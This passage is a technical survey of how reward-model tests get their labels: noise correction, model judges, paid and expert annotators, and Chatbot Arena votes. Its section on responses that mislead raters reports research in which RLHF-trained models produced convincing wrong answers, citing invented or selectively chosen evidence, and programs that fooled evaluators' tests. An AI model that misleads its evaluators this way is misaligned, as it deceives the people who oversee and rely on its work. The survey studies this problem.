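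A developer choosing between two existing reward models can avoid most of that labelling by scoring all 7,840 pairs with both models and having raters label only the 780 or so on which the models disagree. The builder of a public test can't do this because they don't know which reward models it will be used to evaluate.

### One label per pair or several

With symmetric, independent errors, a majority of three votes is wrong if at least two of them are. For $e$ = 25% this happens with probability

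$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3\approx 0.156,$$

so the error rate falls to about 16% and the noise ceiling rises to 84%. The labels look much better. But a budget of 3,000 labels then covers only 1,000 pairs, and a test with 3,000 single labels is actually more precise when $e$ is known:

| Use of 3,000 labels | Label error | Observed accuracy if $a$ = 80% | Standard error of $A$ | Standard error of corrected $a$ |
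|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one label each | 25% | 65% | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 16% | 71% | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

Dorner and Hardt proved a similar result for ranking. With a large enough budget, single labels give the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers, and a reward model that chooses between two responses is a classifier in their sense. Taking three votes per pair multiplies the observed gap between the classifiers by $1+2e(1-e)$, which is 1.375 here and never more than 1.5. Tripling the number of pairs instead divides the sampling error by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also compared the options exactly for smaller budgets, and single labels were best in all of the nearly five billion configurations they checked.

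However, their model leaves out the cost of preparing new pairs. In the example above, three votes are better for estimating $a$ if preparing a pair costs more than about 0.86 times as much as labelling it. Preparation can realistically cost that much when prompts need manual screening or when strong generators produce few usable errors.

Using one label per pair also works badly if the label errors favour the worse reward model. With the raters who prefer longer responses, the reward model that ignores length is truly better than the one that favours it (82% against 80%) but scores lower on their labels (66% against 71%). Dorner and Hardt show that in such cases adding pairs only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Combining many votes per pair can help if the raters are right more often than not on every kind of pair. In this example it would help slowly, since a majority of 101 votes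 would still be wrong in about 16% of the pairs whose shorter response is better. If most raters preferred the worse response, extra votes would make the majority label more likely to be wrong.

Repeated labels have another use. A set with one label per pair gives no indication of $e$, but a second label on some of the pairs does. Two independent raters disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $D=2e(1-e)$. Hence

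$$e=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}.$$

If raters disagree on 37.5% of the pairs, $e$ is 25%. With second labels on 500 pairs, the standard error of $e$ is 2.2 points, which adds about 2.6 points of uncertainty to the estimated true accuracy of a reward model that scores 65%. Adding pairs with only one label each would not reduce this uncertainty. It matters less when comparing two reward models, because the same $e$ applies to both.

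The estimate is also accurate only if raters make errors independently. Two raters who both favor longer responses often make the same mistake, so in the earlier example they would disagree on only 29.5% of the pairs, and the formula would put $e$ at 18% instead of 25%. Only a more accurate source of labels, such as an expert or an answer key, would uncover the shared mistakes. A reasonable plan is to label most pairs once, relabel a random sample, and send part of that sample to an expert. Dorner and Hardt likewise recommend collecting several labels per pair on a small initial sample, so that the builder can revise the instructions and the choice of raters before the main collection.

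### Replacing gold labels with model judgments

Using a language model to judge pairs costs much less than using a person. Hong and colleagues, for example, used another reward model for all their gold labels. But a model judge has its own errors and preferences. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the best results possible from combining many model judgments with a few gold labels.

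The basic method uses the gold labels to measure the judge's bias. Let $s$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the gold label and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the same for agreement with the judge. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ pairs with both labels, the estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big).$$

Suppose a reward model agrees with the judge on 78% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs with both labels, it agrees with the judge on 79% and with the gold labels on 74%. The judge's labels overstate accuracy by five points on those 500 pairs, so subtracting five points from 78% gives an estimate of 73%. A refined version of this method gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

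Dorner and colleagues proved that even with unlimited judgments, no unbiased method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. For a reward model with 80% accuracy and a judge whose errors are independent of the reward model's, the largest possible reduction is 26% if the judge is 80% accurate, 53% if it is 90% accurate and 73% if it is 95% accurate. The reduction is smaller if the judge shares the reward model's mistakes, perhaps because both come from the same base model.

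When the judge is no more accurate than the reward model, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. When the two disagree on a pair, exactly one is right, and because the judge is no more accurate overall, it is right on at most half of these pairs. Its disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the reward model made a mistake. The judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half, however many pairs it labels.

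In their experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible saving in gold labels stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving somewhat. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could in theory save up to three quarters of the labels, so model judgments are more useful for testing weak reward models than for testing the best ones.

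Relying on a judge's labels without any gold labels is riskier. If several reward models are right wherever the judge is right, and also right on some items the judge gets wrong, the best of them disagrees with the judge most often and scores lowest. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-4 as the judge, which was 84% accurate on the knowledge test. They created increasingly accurate fictitious models by replacing Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with correct ones, and scoring them with GPT-4's labels ranked them in reverse order. With a weaker judge, Llama 3 70B, the ranking of ten real models was also badly out of order.

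### When to ask for a gold label

These limits apply when the builder chooses the pairs for gold labelling at random. Paying an expert to label pairs where the judge is almost certainly right seems wasteful. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows when to escalate from a weak check to a strong one. The paper deals with whether to accept a language model's answer, but much of its solution also applies to choosing pairs for gold labelling.

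The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects answers that score below a low threshold, accepts those that score above a high one, and sends the rest to the strong check. If the score is calibrated, some rule of this form is optimal, but it saves few strong checks unless many scores are close to 0 or 1.

On small Sudoku puzzles, using strong checks at every step gave a 44.2% success rate and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective method reached 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and weak checks alone reached 33.6%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where the weak scores were less decisive, the selective method reached 60% with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks.

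The method also sends the strong check a few randomly chosen cases where the weak check is confident. Otherwise, if the weak check started making confident errors, they would go undetected. Test builders also need these random checks because the pairs that are difficult for a judge do not represent the whole set.

For instance, a judge might be confident about 7,000 of 10,000 pairs. The builder could get gold labels for the other 3,000 and for a random 350 of the 7,000. Each of the 350 then represents 20 pairs, so if the judge is wrong on 14 of the 350, it is probably wrong on about 280 of the 7,000. The estimate of the reward model's accuracy would likewise count each of the 350 pairs 20 times, because otherwise the 3,000 difficult pairs would dominate it.

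Selective labelling probably does not get far past the limit of one half. Dorner and colleagues divided the questions into groups and corrected the judge within each. For the strongest models, this rarely saved more than half of the gold labels that grouped sampling needed without a judge. Kiyani and colleagues guarantee their method's error rate only on average over all cases, so a judge could stay within its permitted error rate overall while making most of its mistakes on long responses.

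## Labels from paid annotators and experts

The most direct way to label a new pair of responses is to pay someone to read both and choose the better one. The test's builders decide who reads the responses, what instructions they follow and what happens when annotators disagree. These decisions determine what the labels mean and most of their cost.

### From instructions to a label

Annotators need written guidelines because "better" can mean many things. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) judged a summary of a Reddit post by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Guidelines also have to cover awkward cases, such as whether a mathematics grader should accept a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

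Builders then check that annotators apply the guidelines as intended. They may set a qualification test, or label some items themselves, have annotators label the same items, and discuss the differences with them. Repeating this comparison during the project shows whether the annotators' standards have changed.

Annotators can do more than pick the better response. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models that judge images as well as text, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had annotators first rate each response from 0 to 3 on points such as faithfulness to the prompt and technical flaws. The annotators gave short reasons for their ratings and then chose one of six verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". They did not know which model had produced which response.

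Several people usually judge each item, even though labeling more pairs once each often gives a more precise score. One reason to collect several labels is that they show which items people disagree about. For the image-editing reward test in *SpatialReward* (2026), five experts rated each edited image good, medium or bad, and the majority rating became the label. If fewer than three agreed, an expert reviewed the image. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) used eight image-editing experts, and in a first stage three annotators independently reviewed the outputs to propose pairs.

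Other builders drop the pairs on which raters disagree. This avoids the cost of a further review but leaves only pairs with a fairly clear winner. A reward model's accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of how well it judges the close comparisons it also has to make in training.

### Early laboratory practice

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had reason to supervise their labellers closely. In an earlier project on summaries, labellers had given high ratings to model-written summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. The labellers liked summaries that copied text from the source, and the trained model copied heavily.

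For the new project, the researchers hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement, since even the researchers who defined the task disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The full dataset has 64,832 comparisons, and labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training part.

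Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on the Reddit summaries and tested them on summaries of news articles. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

If labellers make independent errors, 66.9% agreement means that about 21% of single labels are wrong. A perfect reward model would then score about 79%, so the agreement rate is not the highest possible score. Correcting for the same noise puts the larger reward model's true accuracy at about 78%, close to the 79% accuracy of a single labeller. Its measured score could still rise by 13 points.

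Another test measured how often reward models preferred summaries that labellers had improved with small edits over the originals. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This bias toward length barely shows in the overall figure, so a test builder has to group the pairs by length to find it.

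The researchers also collected labels on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. The reward models agreed with labellers on about 62% of pairs of these summaries. ROUGE is an older measure that counts overlapping words between a summary and a human-written one. Its agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on samples from the starting models to about 50% on samples from the trained policies, so the earlier figure would have been a poor guide to ROUGE's usefulness after training.

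A further experiment used policies trained against an earlier reward model with different strengths of optimisation. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Summary quality improved under light optimisation. With stronger optimisation it declined while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Detecting this decline required new labels on the policies' own summaries.

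*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons from annotators in weekly batches. The responses came from recent versions of the chat model, so that the reward model would stay accurate as that model changed. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of pairs overall. It was right on 80.7% of pairs where the chosen response was "significantly better", 67.5% where it was "better", 60.9% where it was "slightly better", and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. The safety reward model's accuracy on the safety test set fell more steeply across the same categories, from 94.3% to 55.3%.

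Part of the decline must come from the labels, since an unsure annotator's choice is close to random. The decline also means that overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If half the pairs were "significantly better" and half unsure, the helpfulness reward model would score about 68%. If one fifth were "significantly better" and four fifths unsure, the same model would score about 60%. Meta's later batches contained more unsure verdicts because the chat models had improved and their responses were closer in quality. A developer who sees accuracy fall from one batch to the next should therefore compare accuracy at each preference strength before blaming the reward model.

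### Selecting pairs that people agree on

Hu and colleagues, also at Meta, built a much more selective test. It has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: making an image from a description, editing an image, writing a response that mixes text and images, and reasoning about images. The responses came from 23 models and agents (systems that can call tools, such as an image generator), and seven to eleven of these answered each prompt. The models included GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for reasoning.

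For the first three tasks, the researchers removed easy pairs before paying for labels. Nine models judged every pair twice, once with the responses in each order, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts favoured the same response.

Professional annotators from Surge AI, a labelling company, then judged 5,900 pairs for $85 an hour. Each pair got three independent ratings, about 17,700 in all. The researchers removed pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, the average fell in the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was a tie. This left 3,000 pairs, about half of the total. If each rating took five minutes, the work would have taken 1,475 hours and cost about $125,000, or $42 for each remaining pair.

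Annotators agreed with each other on 95.6% of the remaining pairs, but the researchers had selected those pairs partly for agreement, which can inflate the figure. Three raters choosing at random would all agree on a quarter of the pairs, and a test set containing only those pairs would show 100% agreement. Selecting for agreement does remove errors, though. If raters are independently wrong 25% of the time, the label is wrong on only 3.6% of the pairs where all three agree. A new group of raters judging the selected pairs would give a fairer estimate of human accuracy.

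Hu and colleagues report human agreement above 90% and a best model average of 76.3%, but some of that gap comes from the two filters. The first removed pairs that nearly all the models found easy, and the second removed pairs that people found difficult. The first filter also removed any pair on which almost all nine models would have made the same mistake, because it checked only whether they agreed with one another. Hu and colleagues argue that the high threshold and the variety of models limit the bias.

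Most of the models in the main comparison were general-purpose models instructed to pick the better response. These scores are the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, again using both orders of each pair.

| Model | Image from text | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
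| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o voted on which pairs to remove, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B did not. This may have lowered the three voters' scores by a few points relative to the other two models, because the voting procedure ensured that the voters mostly agreed with the majority on the removed pairs.

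The older trained reward models did poorly. On images made from text, ImageReward scored 54.0%, HPSv2 54.7% and PickScore 58.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from the output of much older image generators and could not judge newer images well. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this response shift from that of the base model, which is older and weaker in all three than in more recent reward models. HPSv3, a newer reward model, scored 60.2%. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later reported 64.2% on images from text and 70.3% on editing for their own reward model, which writes an explanation before scoring. With eight billion parameters, it roughly matches the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B on images from text and beats it by three points on editing.

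A little over half of the pairs contain two responses from the same model. On text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of same-model pairs and 79.7% of cross-model pairs, and the other leading models had similar gaps on all three image generation tasks. On reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well on same-model pairs (78.7%) as on cross-model pairs (79.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on same-model pairs. This agrees with what *RewardBench 2* found for factual questions, and suggests that same-model pairs are harder mainly when people judge general quality.

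For the reasoning task, the researchers combined answer keys with human labels. Three annotators checked each response with a correct final answer for major reasoning errors. A response could be the preferred one in a pair only if all three found none. The rejected response either had a wrong answer or reached the right answer through reasoning that all three considered badly flawed, which an answer key alone would not have caught.

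These labels revealed a strong bias toward responses with images. When one response in a pair included images and the other was only text, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if the better response had images, but only 38.9% if the better response was text alone. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a gap of 17.9 points.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the earlier test in this series, had 5,211 expert-annotated comparisons. The best models on it, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. They were older than the models evaluated on the newer test, so the similar scores on the two tests do not mean that models had stopped improving.

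### Mathematicians reading proofs

Checking a proof takes an annotator much longer than judging which of two pictures better fits a description, which can often be done within minutes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected expert labels for solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. It sampled solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without web search or code, and kept 200 after removing those with faulty output or a few overlong steps. Most of the problems are open-ended, so 78.5% of the solutions have no short final answer that a program could compare with a key.

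Turing, a specialist annotation company, provided 52 graders, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solution beside them as they marked each step right or wrong, but their guidelines allowed for other valid approaches. If a step used a theorem, the grader had to check that the theorem's conditions held. Any step that depended on an earlier error counted as wrong, even if the new calculation was correct.

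The researchers first graded three solutions themselves, discussed them with the graders and revised the instructions. After the initial grading, every solution went through three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. For 200 solutions this comes to about 510 hours, which is consistent with the researchers' total of more than 500. At Surge's rate of $85 an hour, this work would have cost about $43,000, or $217 per solution, though Turing's rate may have been different.

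The finished set has 1,860 steps, 1,080 of them correct. It tests verifiers, models that check the steps of a solution. Some are process reward models, which score each step instead of the whole response. Others are general-purpose models instructed to find mistakes.

A verifier that marked every step correct would be right 58% of the time, so Pandit and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps. The same verifier would score 100% on correct steps and 0% on incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

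| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% |

The weak verifiers accepted nearly everything. This would be dangerous in training, because a policy would get almost the same reward for a flawed proof as for a sound one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first mistake in a solution, but only 37.3 on the same task here. Both scores are harmonic means of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Pandit and colleagues changed both the problems and the generators, so it is unclear how much of the drop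 came from the new responses.

Locating the first mistake was harder than detecting that a solution contained one. GPT-5 marked 93.7% of the flawed solutions as flawed, but when asked directly for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for only 62.7%. Longer reasoning helped the verifiers. For gpt-oss-20B, one slower attempt did much better than a majority vote over several quick attempts, which made almost no difference.

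The test is smaller than its step count suggests. An early error makes every step that depends on it wrong, so the 780 incorrect steps are far from independent. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these, or 85.7%, with a standard error of more than five points. Even after hundreds of hours of expert work, the estimate of how often a verifier rejects a correct proof has a wide margin of error.

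### Having people check a model's labels

A cheaper approach is to have a model make the labels and a person check them. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a scoring guide for each task, based on a reference answer. Fixed rules or a commercial language model then scored responses from about 30 generators, and these scores determined which response in each pair was labeled better. One annotator checked every pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the label.

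The labels are therefore not new expert judgments in the way that Hard2Verify's are. If the annotator disagrees with the scoring model, the pair is removed rather than relabelled. The test then has almost no examples of mistakes that the scoring model makes and people notice, so a reward model with the same weaknesses will score higher than it should. The preferred responses are also a third longer on average, so a reward model could score higher by favouring length.

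In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. People agreed with the automatic labels about as often, at 80% and 86%. This reasonably supports the scoring method, although the sample is small.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, and the best model trained specifically as a reward model scored 78.3%. Claude's score is slightly above the 84% agreement between people, but this doesn't show that it judges law better than they do. Two raters who make independent errors agree with each other less often than either is right, and Huang and colleagues had already removed the pairs on which a person disputed the label.

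### Responses that mislead raters

All these procedures depend on raters being able to recognise the better response. This becomes less certain as models improve, and RLHF can make the better response harder to recognise because it rewards whatever raters approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem, and compared the verdicts with the known answers. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. After RLHF, some wrong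 answers cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tried.

This is a serious problem for a test on the current policy's responses, because the labels can get worse as training continues even if the builder keeps the same raters and guidelines. The errors may also favour a reward model that makes the same mistakes, as can happen when raters overvalue length. The copied summaries in the earlier OpenAI project also misled raters, though less seriously, and the researchers discovered this by comparing the labellers' judgments with their own.

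An obvious remedy is to give annotators more time. A few minutes per answer is realistic for ordinary preference collection, but Hard2Verify's graders spent an average of an hour and a half on each solution before review. Wen and colleagues' experiment does not show how many of the wrong answers would still have passed after that much work.

Experts should also be harder to mislead. In one of the olympiad solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. The human grader rejected it, noting that the equality "holds only at one point".

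Pandit and colleagues found that the verifiers that caught the most mistakes were roughly the ones that were best at solving hard problems. If the same is true of people, raters who could not solve a problem will miss many of the errors in a plausible solution. Some people hope that raters won't need this much expertise, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. When Pandit and colleagues had the three generators check their own solutions, on most problems each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. This is weak evidence that checking is easier, since a model that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps it had got right.

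Reference solutions reduce the expertise that a rater needs, though the available evidence comes from models. When Huang and colleagues gave the models under test the reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. The benefit was less reliable on legal writing, where GPT-4o fell from 68.6% to 65.3%, perhaps because a good document can differ a lot from the reference. Raters can't use this aid on unsolved problems, which have no reference solution.

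Asking graders to mark each step separately also keeps them from relying on an overall impression of the solution. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, and graders must mark every one. However, some errors don't belong to any step, such as a case missing from a proof, so the guidelines need a special rule for omissions. Hard2Verify also allowed graders to use language models as aids. This probably saved time, but a grader who trusts the aid may miss a mistake that both the aid and the generator make.

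Experts take about two and a half hours per solution, so they cannot label every batch from a policy that changes daily. They can grade a random sample, along with some responses that both the ordinary raters and the reward model rated highly. If a policy has learned to produce responses that mislead both, those responses will be among the highly rated ones.

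## Labels from arena votes

Many people compare chatbots' responses without being paid, because comparison sites give them free access to the models. The best known of these sites is Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS opened in April 2023. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how the site works and analyse its first 240,000 votes, which came from about 90,000 people.

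### From a battle to a vote

A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then clicks one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators call each comparison a battle. They use keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because the voter may no longer be judging blind.

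The site's leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model the one strength score that best fits its wins and losses. A reward model test instead needs the individual battles, each with its prompt, two responses and vote.

Frick and colleagues built the human-preference half of their test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from battles. They started with 50,000 battles among 20 models, weighted so that each model appeared about equally often. Most of the models were popular and ranked high on the site. They favoured models that had already gone through RLHF, expecting their responses to be harder for reward models to score. The models still range from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus down to Llama 3 8B.

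The researchers then removed duplicates, personal data and harmful content, and kept a sample of 16,038 pairs. The votes came from 6,120 people, about 2.6 votes each, and the prompts were in over 121 languages, with a little over half in English. Accuracy excludes pairs that voters called a tie, so it uses fewer than 16,038 pairs.

With harmful conversations removed, the test tells us little about whether a reward model favours correct refusals. Users' reactions might not be good labels for this anyway. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained reward models on ordinary chat logs, using each user's next message as feedback on the previous response. Some users complained when a model correctly refused a request. The researchers corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, in a set of about 186,000. This raised how often their smaller reward model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5%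 to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97% to 72%.

### Scores at release

The highest score in October 2024 was 68.6%, from an ensemble of several general-purpose language models acting as judges. GPT-4o alone scored 67.7%, and the best trained reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 66.6%. (Several of PPE's creators had also worked on Athene.) Most other trained reward models scored between 57% and 65%, and a rule that always picks the longer response scored 59.8%.

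Frick and colleagues also ranked the 20 generators by how often each reward model preferred their responses, and compared these rankings with the one from the human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest pairwise accuracy, 56.6%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human one. The ensemble's ranking had a correlation of 0.97. Each generator appears in about 1,600 battles, so a reward model can be wrong about many pairs and still rank the generators well if its mistakes don't consistently favour one of them. The rule that picks the longer response had a correlation of only 0.34, although its pairwise accuracy was higher than Skywork's.

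### How noisy is one vote?

Each pair has a single vote from an unknown user, and the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach depends on how many of those votes are wrong. These accuracies may therefore look poor partly because of wrong votes.

Chiang and colleagues provide the best available evidence. They had Berkeley graduate students rejudge random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students, who didn't know which model had written which response, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

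| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena voter and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and the voters' lower agreement mainly to mistakes, such as overlooking a factual error. Each figure comes from at most 160 battles, so the voters' agreement rates have standard errors of about three points or more.

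Averaged over the two columns, the experts disagreed with each other on 15.4% of battles and with the voters on 23.1%. If all errors are independent and symmetric, the first figure gives an expert error rate $e_x$ of 8.4%. An expert and a voter disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $e_x+e_v-2e_xe_v$, where $e_v$ is the voters' error rate. Hence

$$e_v=\frac{0.231-e_x}{1-2e_x}=\frac{0.231-0.084}{0.832}\approx 18\%.$$

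The error rate in PPE is probably higher, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its two opponents and won at least three quarters of the battles, while PPE mostly compares models that are closer in quality. When two responses are about equally good, the vote depends mostly on taste or chance. How often the stronger model wins also depends on the topic. In another experiment, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge responses from an earlier GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The earlier GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations.

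The table shows the true accuracy that each observed score would imply at three possible error rates.

| | Observed | If 18% of votes are wrong | If 25% are wrong | If 29% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer response | 59.8% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Best ensemble in 2024 | 68.6% | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 82% | 91% | 99% |

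The last row is the highest score in a comparison from *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), and it belongs to an eight-billion-parameter reward model from 2025. The paper's own new reward models scored 62.5% and 63.0%. Scores in Peng and colleagues' February 2026 comparison range from 59.2% to 64.6%. Neither comparison covers every model released since 2024, and the general-purpose judges in the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. Still, the best score has risen by only two points in about two years, which would make sense if reward models are getting close to the noise ceiling.

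If votes were wrong 30% of the time, a perfect reward model would score 70%, slightly below the current best score. So the error rate is probably lower, or else the leading model has learned to reproduce the voters' mistakes. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a reward model that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained on 100,000 public arena votes scored 69.4%.

### Length and formatting

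The correction in the table assumes that wrong votes are random, but they aren't if voters overvalue long responses. PPE can't show whether voters do this, because longer responses are sometimes better. But it has separate results for pairs in which the shorter response won.

| | All pairs | Pairs the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble | 68.6% | 55.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
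| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Always picks the longer response | 59.8% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% |

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored lower overall than a rule that ignores content, but it was the best at recognising when the shorter response had won. (The rule's 6.1% should be zero, so the researchers probably measured length in slightly different ways.) Starling-RM-34B scored higher overall than Nemotron but got most of the shorter winners wrong. A developer worried about the policy becoming long-winded might reasonably choose Nemotron, though some of the votes for shorter responses will be mistakes too.

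The site's operators had a similar problem with their leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some lists, which many users found implausible. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the operators introduced style control, which adds four features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry formula: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

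$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalized}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in its response, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 520-token response is hardly longer than a 500-token one (the fraction is 0.02), while a 40-token response is much longer than a 20-token one (0.33).

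The fitted weight was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the other features. With that length weight, a response has about a 56% chance of winning if the two models are equally strong and it leads by one unit of normalized length. When the operators left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long responses tend to have more lists.

With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The operators later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

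Style control may correct too much. A response that explains its reasoning is longer and often also better, and the regression can attribute that quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis doesn't account for this, and hopes to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Style control is also less useful for testing reward models than for ranking chatbots, because it adjusts each chatbot's estimated strength but doesn't change the votes, which a reward model test uses as labels. A test's builder can separately report accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won, as Frick and colleagues did, and compare every score with that of a rule that always picks the longer response.

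### Who votes, and about what

Arena voters are self-selected. Chiang and colleagues expect most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they warn that prompts typed into a chat site may differ from those that businesses or specialists send. The prompts still cover a wide range of topics. An automatic analysis sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total.

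A voter usually knows what they wanted from the response better than a hired annotator would. But they may not know whether the response is correct, especially if they asked because they didn't know the answer.

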